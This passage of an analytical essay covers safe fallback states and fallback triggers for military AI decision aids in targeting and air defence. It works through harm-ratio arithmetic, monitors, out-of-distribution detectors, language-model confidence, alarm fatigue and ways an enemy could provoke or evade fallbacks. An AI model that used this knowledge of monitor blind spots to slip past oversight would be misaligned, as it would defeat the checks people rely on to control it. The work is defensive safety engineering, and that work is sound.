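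The most drastic choice is a full stop, in which the staff abandon the system and its data feeds and work with maps, telephones and written reports. This protects against almost any fault inside the system, including an intruder on its network. But it also gives up the most output, and people working by hand make mistakes too. One of the "safe fail" designs Johnson describes for decision aids alerts operators and reverts to manual operation. That is safe only if the operators can do the job by hand as fast as the situation requires.

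### Forty detections an hour

A hypothetical headquarters illustrates how to compare these choices. Its sensors report 40 detections an hour, and the AI turns each one into a target nomination. Eight analysts each take 12 minutes to review a nomination, so together they can review 40 an hour and just keep up. When they work by hand, each nomination takes an analyst 30 minutes, so the team completes 16 an hour.

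The AI's nominations are wrong 2 percent of the time in normal operation and 20 percent of the time during a certain sensor fault. Review catches half of the wrong nominations, and we assume for simplicity that it never rejects a valid one. Nominations made by hand are wrong 3 percent of the time, assuming the analysts can work from sources unaffected by the fault.

If the headquarters keeps using the AI during the fault, 8 of the 40 nominations each hour are wrong. Review catches 4, so 4 wrong and 32 valid nominations go forward. If it falls back to manual work, it produces 16 nominations an hour and 3 percent are wrong, so 0.48 wrong and 15.52 valid nominations go forward. Each hour of fallback therefore avoids 3.52 wrong nominations and gives up 16.48 valid ones.

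Let k be the harm from one wrong nomination divided by the harm from missing one valid nomination. Falling back is better when:

3.52 × k > 16.48, which means k > 4.7 (approximately)

So the headquarters should fall back if it considers a wrong nomination more than about 4.7 times as bad as a missed valid one. A wrong nomination can kill a family, but only if it leads to a strike, and lawyers and commanders may stop it first. If they stop three out of four wrong nominations and no valid ones, a wrong strike has to be about 19 times as bad as a missed valid one before falling back is better.

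A team can use the ratio k to choose between ways of working, but not to approve a particular strike that somebody doubts. The ICRC holds that people must judge whether attacks are lawful and cannot pass that responsibility to a machine.

When the AI is working normally, with a 2 percent error rate, it and its reviewers pass 0.4 wrong and 39.2 valid nominations an hour, which is better than manual work on both counts. An unnecessary fallback to manual work would lose nearly 24 valid nominations an hour without improving accuracy.

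The break-even point is quite sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Fall back if k is above |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7 |
| Review catches three quarters of wrong nominations | 10.8 |
| Review catches one quarter | 3.0 |
| The fault makes 10% of nominations wrong | 13.5 |
| The fault makes 40% wrong | 1.1 |
| Manual work takes 20 minutes | 2.7 |
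| Manual work takes 60 minutes | 6.4 |
| Manual work is wrong 10% of the time | 7.3 |
| 30 detections an hour | 3.4 |
| 19 detections an hour or fewer | Any value |

The last row is the easiest to act on. At 19 detections an hour, the faulty AI yields about 15.2 valid nominations, slightly fewer than the analysts produce by hand, and it passes more wrong ones than they do. A headquarters on a quiet night can therefore fall back without first agreeing on k.

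The choice of safe state depends heavily on the proportion of errors that review catches, which a headquarters is unlikely to know. Analysts who have come to trust the tool may catch well under half, which would lower the break-even point and strengthen the case for falling back.

The calculation also treats all valid nominations as equally valuable, though analysts working by hand would start with the detections that look most important. If the 16 they choose are worth one and a half times the average, the break-even point falls to about 2.5. They lose this advantage if they rely on the faulty system to identify the important detections. The calculation also omits the 24 detections left over each hour, some of which the staff could return to later.

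The same method works for the milder states. Suppose two sensors each supply 20 detections an hour and only one is faulty. The AI then gets 2 percent of the healthy sensor's detections wrong and 38 percent of the faulty one's, which averages to the same 20 percent. The headquarters could restrict the AI to the healthy sensor, where four analysts can review its 20 nominations. The other four could work on the faulty sensor's detections by hand and complete 8 of the 20.

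Alternatively, the headquarters could require a second 12-minute check of every nomination. Each nomination would then take 24 minutes of staff time, so the eight analysts could check only 20 an hour.

| State during the fault | Wrong per hour | Valid per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays on with normal review | 4.0 | 32.0 |
| Second check catches half of the remaining errors | 1.0 | 16.0 |
| Second check uses another source and catches 90% of them | 0.2 | 16.0 |
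| AI on the healthy sensor only, manual work on the rest | 0.4 | 27.4 |
| All work by hand | 0.5 | 15.5 |

The ordinary second check is a poor choice here. It takes almost as much staff time as manual work and lets through about twice as many errors. For any value of k, either leaving the AI on or working by hand is better. A second check against an independent source takes slightly less staff time than manual work and lets through slightly fewer errors, so nearly all the value of a second check comes from the new information that source provides.

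Restricting the AI to the healthy sensor produces about 12 more valid nominations an hour than manual work, with slightly fewer errors. It is also better than leaving the AI on everywhere once k exceeds about 1.3. However, it requires the staff to know which sensor is faulty. If they pick the wrong one, they will give the AI the bad data and spend their own time on the good data.

### Four tasks compared

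The four tasks below differ in how much time is available, which kind of bad advice does the most harm, and how long people can work without the system. The starting choices in the table are inferences from those differences, and a team would need to check them against its own numbers.

| Task | Time to decide | Main danger | Starting choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate targeting | Hours to days | Wrong advice | Raw data or a full stop |
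| Air defence | Seconds to minutes | Wrong and missing advice | Restricted functions with fixed rules |
| Missile warning | Minutes | Depends on who receives the warning | Raw data from separate sensors for some users, normal alerts for others |
| Logistics | Hours to weeks | Missing advice, if it lasts | Earlier model or fixed rules |

Deliberate targeting means planning strikes in advance, usually against targets that will still be there the next day. A delay therefore does little harm, whereas nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building. Going slower can even help, since armed forces recognise "tactical patience" as a way to reduce civilian casualties, according to the ICRC. The ICRC also considers relying on one system's output alone unlikely to meet the legal duty to assess all available information. Full manual work is therefore a reasonable safe state for deliberate targeting, unless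 the target is about to move or is firing on friendly troops.

An air defence battery that holds fire to avoid hitting friendly aircraft may let a real missile through. *A system theoretic safety analysis of friendly fire prevention* (2013), an MIT thesis, applies Leveson's accident model to the opposite mistake, an incident on 22 March 2003 in which an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft. In an essay published by CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, a specialist with more than 35 years on Patriot wrote that he had become less optimistic about using automated systems safely.

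Shutting the system down completely makes little sense for an air defence battery under attack, because the crew could not do the calculations by hand in time. A more promising safe state would keep the radar tracks and simple rules about speed and direction, but withdraw the AI's advice on identity wherever friendly aircraft are flying. The crew would then need another way to identify aircraft there, such as a voice link to air traffic controllers.

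Missile warning serves several users, and the consequences of a false alarm differ greatly between them. Soldiers who run to a shelter for nothing lose ten minutes, but a government that believes a false warning of nuclear attack might launch its own weapons. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, distinguishes preventing an inadvertent launch from being able to intervene once someone has released a weapon. A more sensitive AI could raise the alarm sooner, which would help with intervention, but its false alarms could also make an inadvertent launch more likely.

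One safe state for the whole warning system would therefore be a poor compromise. When staff doubt the AI, they could keep sending its alerts to troops who only need to take cover, but remove its assessments from the reports that inform retaliation. They could then give the people deciding whether to retaliate readings from separate kinds of sensor. Missile warning runs day and night, so the people on watch would need enough relief to sustain this arrangement.

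Logistics leaves the most room for error of the four. Vuletić lists maintenance and supply planning among the tasks that military AI already supports. If the software orders the wrong truck parts, someone can usually send them back. Fixed rules, such as reordering fuel when stocks fall to ten days' supply, can work for weeks, though they require extra stock and transport. But a hospital can run out of blood in hours, and convoys that leave on a fixed timetable are easier to ambush.

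### Whether stopping is safe in war

Stopping may not always be the safe choice for a system that can help to kill people, even if it keeps a headquarters from sending out wrong target nominations.

Whether a state looks safe depends on which losses the analyst listed at the start. Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006), in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*, used a version of STPA to assess American ballistic missile defence, and explained the method with a fictional interceptor. The hazard in their example is an inadvertent missile launch. If the command that enables live fire never arrives, no launch takes place, so they classed the missing command as potentially a "mission assurance concern" that does not contribute to the hazard.

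This is correct for the hazard they were analysing, but people in a city the interceptor was meant to protect would consider the missing command very dangerous. Leveson and Thomas count "loss of mission" as a loss, so a team that follows their handbook could add a second hazard in which an incoming missile reaches a defended area. A missing fire command would then be an unsafe control action. *E-LENS* (2025) describes safe states in STPA as those acceptable to stakeholders, so the team has to decide whose acceptance counts. Soldiers under fire and civilians near a target might well disagree about what is acceptable for the same headquarters.

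This supports the argument that inaction in combat can itself be a failure, because launchers keep firing if a unit stops looking for them. Switching off a tool can also harm the civilians this is meant to protect. ICRC records the view that decision-support systems can help forces comply with the law by analysing more information more quickly. If staff switch off the tool that marks schools and hospitals near a target but keep striking at the same rate, the civilians nearby may be worse off.

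At the invented headquarters, manual work produces 15.52 valid nominations and 0.48 wrong ones each hour. A complete halt would prevent both, so it is better than manual work only if a wrong nomination is more than about 32 times as bad as a missed valid one. Some commanders would accept that ratio for a planned campaign in a crowded city, but few would accept it while rockets were landing on their own troops.

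However, the argument from inaction shows only that the headquarters needs to keep working. That justifies trusting the faulty AI only if every degraded mode is worse, and in the example the restricted mode is better than leaving the AI on for almost any plausible k. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) similarly favour "graceful degradation" over outright failure in military software. They also caution that much of the civilian technology they want to adapt still needs testing under hostile conditions.

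Continuing to use the system is sometimes the least bad option. An air defence crew with twenty seconds left and no prepared alternative may have to act on advice it doubts. But crews often lack an alternative because of earlier decisions about design and training, so a team that still has months to prepare one has little excuse for not doing so.

Commanders can also abuse the argument from inaction, because almost any commander in combat can claim that stopping is dangerous. The best protection is to agree on k, or at least a rough range for it, before the operation. Planners could ask commanders and lawyers how many valid nominations they would give up to avoid one wrong one, and record a separate answer for each task and level of threat. k would be much higher for an air defence battery beside a busy civilian airport in peacetime than for the same battery during a missile attack, so the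 safe state might also differ.

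## Deciding when to fall back

Once a headquarters has a value for k, it knows when a fallback is justified, but only if the staff know there is a fault. Usually they have only signs of one, such as a frozen screen, a strange image or a run of rejected nominations. Somebody has to decide in advance which signs are enough to trigger the fallback. Every kind of trigger misses some faults, so a headquarters needs several, but each one adds false alarms.

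### Watchdogs, heartbeats and input checks

A watchdog timer is a counter that runs down towards zero. Working software resets it at regular intervals. If the software freezes or crashes, the resets stop, and the watchdog starts the fallback when the count reaches zero. A heartbeat does the same job across a network. The ranking tool sends a short message every few seconds, and the receiving computer raises an alarm after, say, three have gone missing. Both methods are fast, need few resources, and catch crashes, freezes and broken connections. They give few false alarms on a good network, but a radio link that keeps dropping out can cause more.

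Heartbeats don't detect problems with the content of a tool's inputs or outputs. A tool can send perfect heartbeats for an hour while it repeatedly ranks the same stale image. Engineers can attach evidence to each heartbeat, such as the time of the newest image or the tool's answer to a test image they have already labelled. A stuck feed or a badly damaged model then triggers the alarm too.

An input check compares incoming data with fixed rules before the data reach the model. It might reject images more than an hour old, coordinates outside the area of operations, or files without the drone's digital signature. The check catches missing timestamps, swapped digits and crude forgeries, but misses misleading data that satisfy the rules, such as a picture of a good decoy.

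Input checks also lose their value if they are too convenient. The Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine, compared the settings an operator made by hand with those entered at the console, and allowed treatment only if they matched. Operators complained that entering the data took too long. *The Operator Interface* recounts that the manufacturer then let them copy the treatment data by pressing the return key, and that this shortcut played a part in several accidents. An analyst who pastes the same grid reference into both boxes of a confirmation form defeats the check in the same way.

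### Leaving the domain

A domain monitor compares measured conditions with the limits the designers wrote down. For the brigade's vehicle-ranking tool, it could check the drone's position against a map of open desert, along with the camera type and the light level. The monitor can act before the tool makes a mistake, and it works even when nobody knows the right answer. But it misses any condition that nobody listed or that no instrument measures. In this example, it would miss new paint on the enemy's vehicles because it checks only position, camera type and light.

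Commanders have to set some of the limits. CSET recommends that they set the time, place and context in which a unit may use a decision-support system, and prepare their forces to change its settings as conditions and tolerance for risk change. If an order allows one tool in one valley until Friday, the monitor can check for use outside those limits. A general-purpose language model is harder to monitor this way, because staff can ask it almost anything. CSET warns that flexible systems without well-defined uses can confuse operators and lead to misuse.

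### Unfamiliar inputs

A detector for unfamiliar inputs scores how closely each image resembles the model's training data and raises an alarm when the score is too low. Because it doesn't need a list of conditions, it could in principle catch unexpected inputs that a domain monitor misses, but current detectors still miss many of them.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built an especially hard test from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Earlier researchers had rechecked its 50,000 test images and left 2,597 without a class. Annotators examined these again and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside all 1,000 classes. One showed a Denison barb, a small fish originally labeled as an electric ray. The team then set each detector to accept 95 percent of familiar images, with false alarms on the other 5 percent, and counted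 how many of the 655 unfamiliar images it also accepted.

Researchers tried eight image classifiers with 21 detectors each. The best combination accepted 64 percent of the unfamiliar images. Models that match pictures with text did better when given a list of lookalikes for each class, but even the best of these accepted 51 percent. Sampling error on 655 images is under 4 points, too small to explain the result. Older tests are much easier. One of the classifiers accepted 65 percent on this test, but only 12 to 19 percent on three earlier sets that had been cleaned of mislabelled images.

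More than half of the 655 images show something closely related to the class they were originally labelled as, such as another breed of dog. A headquarters faces the same difficulty when a new launcher looks like an old truck. The test covers new kinds of object, so its miss rates may not apply to a familiar object with a new appearance, such as a repainted vehicle.

When the researchers supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the best model missed only 6 percent. Nobody has a complete list of such objects in a war, but intelligence staff usually have a partial list of enemy vehicles that the tool was not built to recognise. Giving the detector that list should be an easy way to improve detection.

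A team should test detectors on its own imagery, at the threshold it intends to use, rather than buy the one with the best published score. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector changes from one domain to another. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which uses 3.1 million images, cautions that a detector can separate familiar from unfamiliar images well overall and still raise too many false alarms at the threshold where it has to operate.

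Counting flags over an hour makes a weak detector a fairly good trigger for falling back when a change affects every image, though it remains a poor trigger for a single unfamiliar object. Suppose the detector flags 5 percent of familiar images and 49 percent of unfamiliar ones, and the headquarters receives 40 images an hour. A normal hour produces about 2 flags, while an hour of images from unfamiliar terrain produces about 20. A single unfamiliar vehicle raises the expected count only from 2 to about 2.4.

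### Abstaining when confidence is low

A model can also abstain on a single item, which means returning it to the staff without an answer. A rising share of abstentions can trigger a fallback for the whole system.

C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for this in 1957 and 1970. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer cost nothing and an abstention cost c. If the most likely answer is right with probability p, giving it costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining is at least as good when c is no more than 1 − p, so the rule is:

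answer if p > 1 − c, otherwise abstain

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the model should answer only if p is above 0.8.

The same reasoning works with k, the ratio of harms in the headquarters example. If a nomination is valid with probability p, the expected harm is (1 − p) × k from passing it on and p from withholding it. The headquarters should pass it on if p is above k / (k + 1), which is 0.8 when k is 4 and 0.95 when k is 19.

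*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which is impossible in practice. The worked example from 2020 partly answers this objection, because the rule depends only on which side of the threshold p falls. Confusing 0.88 with 0.96 doesn't change the decision when the threshold is 0.8. But a model that reports 0.95 when it is right 70 percent of the time will answer when it should abstain.

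Conformal prediction uses examples with known answers to set a cut-off, rather than relying on the model's own probabilities. The team collects examples the model has not learned from and scores how badly the model's output fits the right answer for each. If the team has 99 examples and wants to be right 90 percent of the time, it sorts the scores from best to worst fit and uses the 90th as the cut-off. For a new image, the tool lists every class whose score is no worse than the cut-off. If the list contains only "launcher", the tool gives that answer. If the list contains both "launcher" and "milk tanker", or is empty, the tool abstains.

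The list contains the right class at least 90 percent of the time, however poor the model is, though a poor model produces long lists. This is because the new image's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the old scores, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being in the first 90.

That step depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the old examples and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. This assumption can easily fail in war. If the 99 images come from a summer exercise and the new one from a winter battle, or if the enemy has repainted its vehicles, the new score is more likely to be among the worst and the 90 percent guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee is also an average over all images. If launchers are rare, the tool could be right on 95 percent of trucks and only 50 percent of launchers and still reach 90 percent overall.

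Conformal prediction is therefore best for ordinary uncertainty inside the domain. It cannot replace the domain monitor, because it relies on conditions staying the same, which is what the domain monitor checks.

### How well language models report uncertainty

Engineers can get a confidence figure from a language model by asking the model for one, reading the probabilities it gave to the words it produced, or asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree.

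ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the first method. They put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. They scored the results with the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25 percent would score 0.1875.

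The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the imaginary guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst by far at 0.367, although it was one of the newer models in the test. A headquarters that replaces its model therefore needs to measure the new model's confidence before relying on the old thresholds.

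Staff work involves searching through documents more than answering multiple-choice questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six recent models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. The models answered 83 to 89 percent correctly when the folder held only the relevant documents, but 68 to 81 percent when it also held irrelevant ones. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

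In a separate chart-reading quiz, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84 percent, so their stated confidence did not show which one to trust. The study is small, its only author works at a company, and his own audit found that several conclusions depend on how he graded the answers.

A model's word probabilities can be a more accurate measure of confidence than the confidence it states, if the supplier gives access to them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared stated confidence with internal confidence that the researchers had corrected after the fact. Across four models, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, and corrected internal confidence differed by 3 to 11.

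How well uncertainty measures detect errors also depends on the task. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 of them on four tasks. It scored each by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so a coin toss would score 0.5. Most measures worked moderately well or better on short factual questions. On summaries and other answers based on supplied documents, the task closest to intelligence work, many scored only a little above chance. For one model, the length of the answer predicted errors better than any of the 46 measures.

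Those models were small and old. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports AUROC values between 0.59 and 0.85 for a model in OpenAI's GPT-4o family, which is larger but also out of date. Current models may well give different values. Results varied between tasks in both studies, so a team should measure uncertainty on its own task before using it as a trigger.

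### Disagreement between sources

Disagreement between two sources is a useful trigger for falling back because it means at least one of them is wrong, and the system can detect it without knowing the right answer. But it doesn't show which source is wrong, and it sometimes gives a false alarm because one report is an hour older than the other. It also misses every case in which both sources contain the same error.

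Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On an average question, 87 percent of the models that got it wrong chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Using better models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more on their errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

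A formula in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows how much this matters. If N opinions have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to estimate quantities and found correlations of roughly 0.65 between their errors, after limiting the effect of extreme cases. With N = 15 and ρ = 0.65, the formula implies that the 15 models would be worth about 1.5 independent ones.

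Comparing different kinds of evidence is more promising than comparing models. A radar track, a photograph and a report from a soldier on the ground seldom go wrong for the same reason.

### Drift in outcomes

Drift is a gradual change in how often a system is right. To detect it, staff compare recent results with those from when the system entered service. Because this comparison uses actual outcomes, it can reveal faults that every other monitor has missed. However, the outcomes arrive late or never, and they are a biased sample. Staff usually learn what was at a place they struck but seldom what was at a place they left alone, so the record includes few of the launchers that were missed.

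Counting the nominations that reviewers reject can reveal a fault sooner. In the example headquarters, where the AI produces 40 nominations an hour and reviewers catch half of the wrong ones, they reject an average of 0.4 an hour in normal operation and 4 an hour during the fault. If errors are independent, an alarm triggered by three or more rejections in an hour would go off falsely in about 0.75 percent of normal hours. It would detect the fault within one hour 78 percent of the time and within two hours 95 percent of the time. Few monitors would add less work, since reviewers already check the nominations.

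But the alarm depends on reviewers actually checking the tool's nominations. If they have come to trust the tool and catch only a quarter of its errors, more wrong nominations get through and the fault is harder to detect. The chance of an alarm in the first hour falls from 78 to 32 percent.

### An order from a person

An operator, a commander or a lawyer can order a fallback for reasons that no instrument measures. For example, an operator may know that the "vehicle depot" at the top of the list is a market on Thursdays. A commander may know that a truce begins at noon. A lawyer may see that every estimate of civilian harm for a crowded district is zero, which is hard to believe.

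People are slow and inconsistent at triggering a fallback, and the automation bias that stops them from checking individual nominations also stops them from doubting the system. Rank can also discourage them, since a junior analyst who suspects a fault may not want to deprive a general of his target list. A headquarters can reduce this problem by stating in writing that any of the three may order a fallback on suspicion alone, and that nobody will be punished for an honest false alarm. This will cause more spurious fallbacks, so they should start with the mildest state that covers the suspected fault, such as restricting one function.

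Johnson and colleagues pair human intervention with self-diagnosis, in which the AI checks itself for failures. Self-diagnosis is faster than a person and isn't affected by fatigue. But it can't be the only trigger for falling back, because a fault that corrupts the AI's advice may also corrupt its diagnosis.

### Why a fluent false answer gets through

Suppose a language model summarises thirty intelligence reports and adds a sentence that places a rocket launcher behind a warehouse at 04:00. None of the reports mentions the launcher. The heartbeat continues because the program is running normally. Nothing is wrong with the reports, so they pass the input checks, the domain monitor and the detector for unfamiliar inputs. One false sentence doesn't change the error rate enough to show up as drift. The officer reads it among twenty true sentences in the same style and has no particular reason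 to question it.

A detector could look for unusual outputs instead, but such measures were among the worst that Agnimo and colleagues tested. They plausibly suggest that a false statement need not look unusual because it comes from the same process as a true one.

Falling back when the model's confidence is low would catch some false answers, but not all. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, studied cases in which a model gave a wrong answalthough it gave the right one when asked more directly. The models gave between 9 and 43 percent of these wrong answers with high certainty. The high-certainty errors were also more consistent than other false answers when the researchers reworded the prompt, so asking again often wouldn't reveal them. All three models were small, and the share may differ in larger ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*,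 trace the wider problem to training and testing, which reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty.

If a model wrongly lists a launcher, a second model reading the same reports might leave it out, and the difference would raise an alarm. This comparison is more likely to catch a random invention than a misconception that both models share.

The most direct defence is to trace every statement to its source, a trace Sánchez calls a "receipt". A simple program can hold back any sentence without a receipt, and an analyst can open the cited report to see whether it supports the sentence. This takes time, but it would catch the invented launcher, though not an accurate summary of a false report.

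### The time budget

A trigger also has to work in time. ISO's car standard measures the interval from a fault to the earliest possible harm, and the system has to detect the fault and reach a safe state within it:

detection time + switching time < time from fault to harm

Suppose the example headquarters takes 12 minutes to review a nomination, 30 to get approval from the lawyer and the commander, and 20 to carry out the strike. If the first nomination after the fault is wrong, it could lead to someone's death 62 minutes later. A monitor that reports once an hour can take up to 60 minutes to detect the fault, and the switch to manual work takes perhaps 10 more. The fallback could therefore take 70 minutes, which is 8 minutes too long to prevent the death.

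Running the monitor every 15 minutes reduces the total to 25, but it also creates four chances an hour for a false alarm instead of one. Alternatively, as soon as an alarm sounds, the headquarters could hold any strike that rests on the tool alone, so that the total stops growing while the staff investigate. That works for a planned campaign, but an air defence crew with twenty seconds left has no time to investigate, so its monitor has to work in a second or two and its switch to the fallback has to be automatic.

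The detector that is best on one measure is not always best on another. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for software that learns by trial and error, concludes that a team has to decide whether overall accuracy, false alarms or delay matters most. The time budget can narrow the choice by ruling out detectors that are too slow, however accurate they are.

The switch also has to apply to nominations that have already left the tool. If an officer closes the tool at minute 25 but a wrong nomination stays on the lawyer's desk, the strike can still happen at minute 62.

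### How many alarms are real

Suppose a fault begins in 0.5 percent of hours at the example headquarters. The monitor catches 95 percent of faults and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of sound hours. This sounds like a good monitor. Over 10,000 hours, or nearly fourteen months of continuous operation, it produces these results:

| | Hours | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A fault begins | 50 | 47.5 |
| No fault | 9,950 | 99.5 |
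| Total | 10,000 | 147 |

Only 47.5 of the 147 alarms, or 32 percent, are real. Faults are so rare that even a low false alarm rate produces more false alarms than real ones.

When the staff are certain of the fault, they should fall back if k is above about 4.7. After a single alarm, however, there is a 68 percent chance that nothing is wrong, in which case switching to manual work loses nearly 24 valid nominations an hour for no benefit. Weighting both possibilities by their probability raises the break-even value of k to about 20.

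The headquarters could wait an hour for a second alarm before falling back. If false alarms are independent, two in a row occur in 1 in 10,000 sound hours. Assuming that a monitor that has caught a fault keeps catching it, about 98 percent of double alarms are real. During the extra hour, however, about 4 more wrong nominations get through, compared with roughly 0.5 if the staff worked manually. Waiting also adds an hour to the detection time, which would exceed the time budget above unless the staff hold strikes after the first alarm.

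False alarms are rarely independent, though. A dust storm that sets off a false alarm at two o'clock will probably still be there at three. The table shows what happens as false alarms become more likely to repeat.

| Trigger | Share of alarms that are real | Fall back if k is above |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 32% | 20 |
| Two in a row, 80% of false alarms repeat | 37% | 17 |
| Two in a row, 50% repeat | 49% | 12 |
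| Two in a row, 20% repeat | 70% | 7.6 |
| Two in a row, independent | 98% | 4.8 |

If most false alarms repeat, a second alarm adds almost no evidence of a real fault. A different sign in the same hour is usually better than a repeat. For example, the headquarters could fall back when the monitor raises an alarm and reviewers also reject three or more nominations. If the two signs are independent, about 98 percent of these combined alarms are real and the headquarters doesn't have to wait an hour, but the rule catches only 74 percent of faults in the first hour.

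A reading that hovers around the threshold also keeps the headquarters switching in and out of the fallback. If it falls back whenever a warning score exceeds 0.70, and the hourly scores are 0.68, 0.72, 0.69, 0.71 and 0.66, it would switch four times in five hours, and the analysts would spend much of that time changing desks.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which uses one threshold to leave normal operation and a stricter one to return. A heating thermostat works this way when it switches on at 18 °C and off at 20 °C. If the headquarters falls back when the score rises above 0.70 but returns only when it drops below 0.50, the same scores cause one switch instead of four. However, a false alarm also keeps the headquarters in fallback for longer, so the gap between the thresholds should be only as wide as the score's normal fluctuation requires.

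### When staff stop heeding alarms

Even a monitor that works perfectly can fail to protect people if staff have learned to ignore it. The Therac-25 is a well-known example. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive radiation overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

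The machine could stop in two ways when it detected an error. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset, while a "treatment pause" let the operator proceed just by pressing the P key, up to five times before the machine required a reset. The screen often showed just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain.

Most of these halts had nothing to do with patient safety. According to *The Operator Interface*, a therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to the malfunctions. She had also heard during her training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

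In an opinion piece for Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, applies the case to military AI. He argues that a person whose only job is to approve what a machine does is a design failure, not a safeguard. He writes that Therac-25 operators restarted the machine "dozens or hundreds of times a day". That is well above the 40 the therapist reported, but his argument doesn't depend on the higher figure.

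The example headquarters hears an alarm about every 68 hours, so one monitor is unlikely to have this effect. Ten similar monitors for ten different faults would together produce a false alarm about every ten hours, or roughly one each shift. The main countermeasure is therefore fewer and better alarms. The staff should review every false alarm and remove or repair any monitor that keeps producing them.

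It also helps to tell the operator what is wrong and what to do. The message "Images from drone 3 are two hours old; do not use its targets" is much harder to dismiss than "malfunction 54". A routine fault should not look or sound like a dangerous one. Continuing after an alarm for a dangerous fault should require more than a single keypress, such as a written reason and a second person's agreement, and a supervisor should see how often each shift continues after these alarms.

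Some protection should not depend on the operator. The older Therac-20 had the same software error that caused two of the Therac-25 deaths, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences, as *The Therac-25 Incidents* explains. The equivalent for a headquarters is a separate, simple program that holds back any nominated target that is on a list of protected sites, whatever the analyst clicks.

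### When an enemy provokes the alarm

An enemy who knows that a headquarters falls back when its monitors raise an alarm can try to trigger one. It could jam a data link until the heartbeat signal stops, paint strange patterns on vehicles to trigger the detector for unfamiliar inputs, or send false reports so that two sources disagree. Johnson and colleagues list jamming or shutdown by an adversary among the failures of a military decision aid, but give no example.

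The example headquarters loses about 142 valid nominations when it falls back to manual work for six hours. An enemy could trigger such a fallback without breaking into the software or fooling it, and could time it for the start of an attack.

Raising the thresholds for falling back helps an enemy who wants to corrupt the advice quietly. Letting a commander override every alarm during an attack also helps, because the enemy could provoke a few harmless alarms before attempting a real deception.

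A better defence is to limit each fallback to the part of the system that the alarm concerns. If the alarm involves one of two sensors, the headquarters can keep using the AI for the other sensor and do the affected sensor's work by hand, which halves the loss to about 71 valid nominations over the six hours. This response is also right if the alarm is real, so the staff don't have to guess the enemy's intention before they act.

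The headquarters can also require a second sign, one the enemy would find hard to influence, before falling back. Jamming a radio link doesn't change a test image stored inside the headquarters, so if the tool still ranks that image correctly, the problem is probably in the link, not the model. Keeping the exact thresholds secret and changing them occasionally makes alarms harder to provoke on purpose, although an enemy can still learn something by watching how the headquarters reacts.

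A sudden cluster of alarms is also a warning of possible enemy action. Someone should compare the alarms with reports of jamming and enemy movement, and tell the commander if they coincide. The best way to deter an enemy from provoking a fallback is probably to have one that works well, because the enemy gains little if the headquarters barely slows down.

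## Building the switch and what it switches to

Once a trigger fires, a switch has to stop the AI's output from reaching people and replace it. Aircraft engineers have built switches like this around software they can't fully verify. Much of their design carries over to a headquarters, but their way of calculating when to switch does not.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture has three parts. An advanced controller does the job well but is too complicated to verify. A baseline controller is less capable but simple enough to verify. A decision module, also simple and verified, checks each command from the advanced controller before it takes effect and hands over to the baseline controller if the command would be unsafe.

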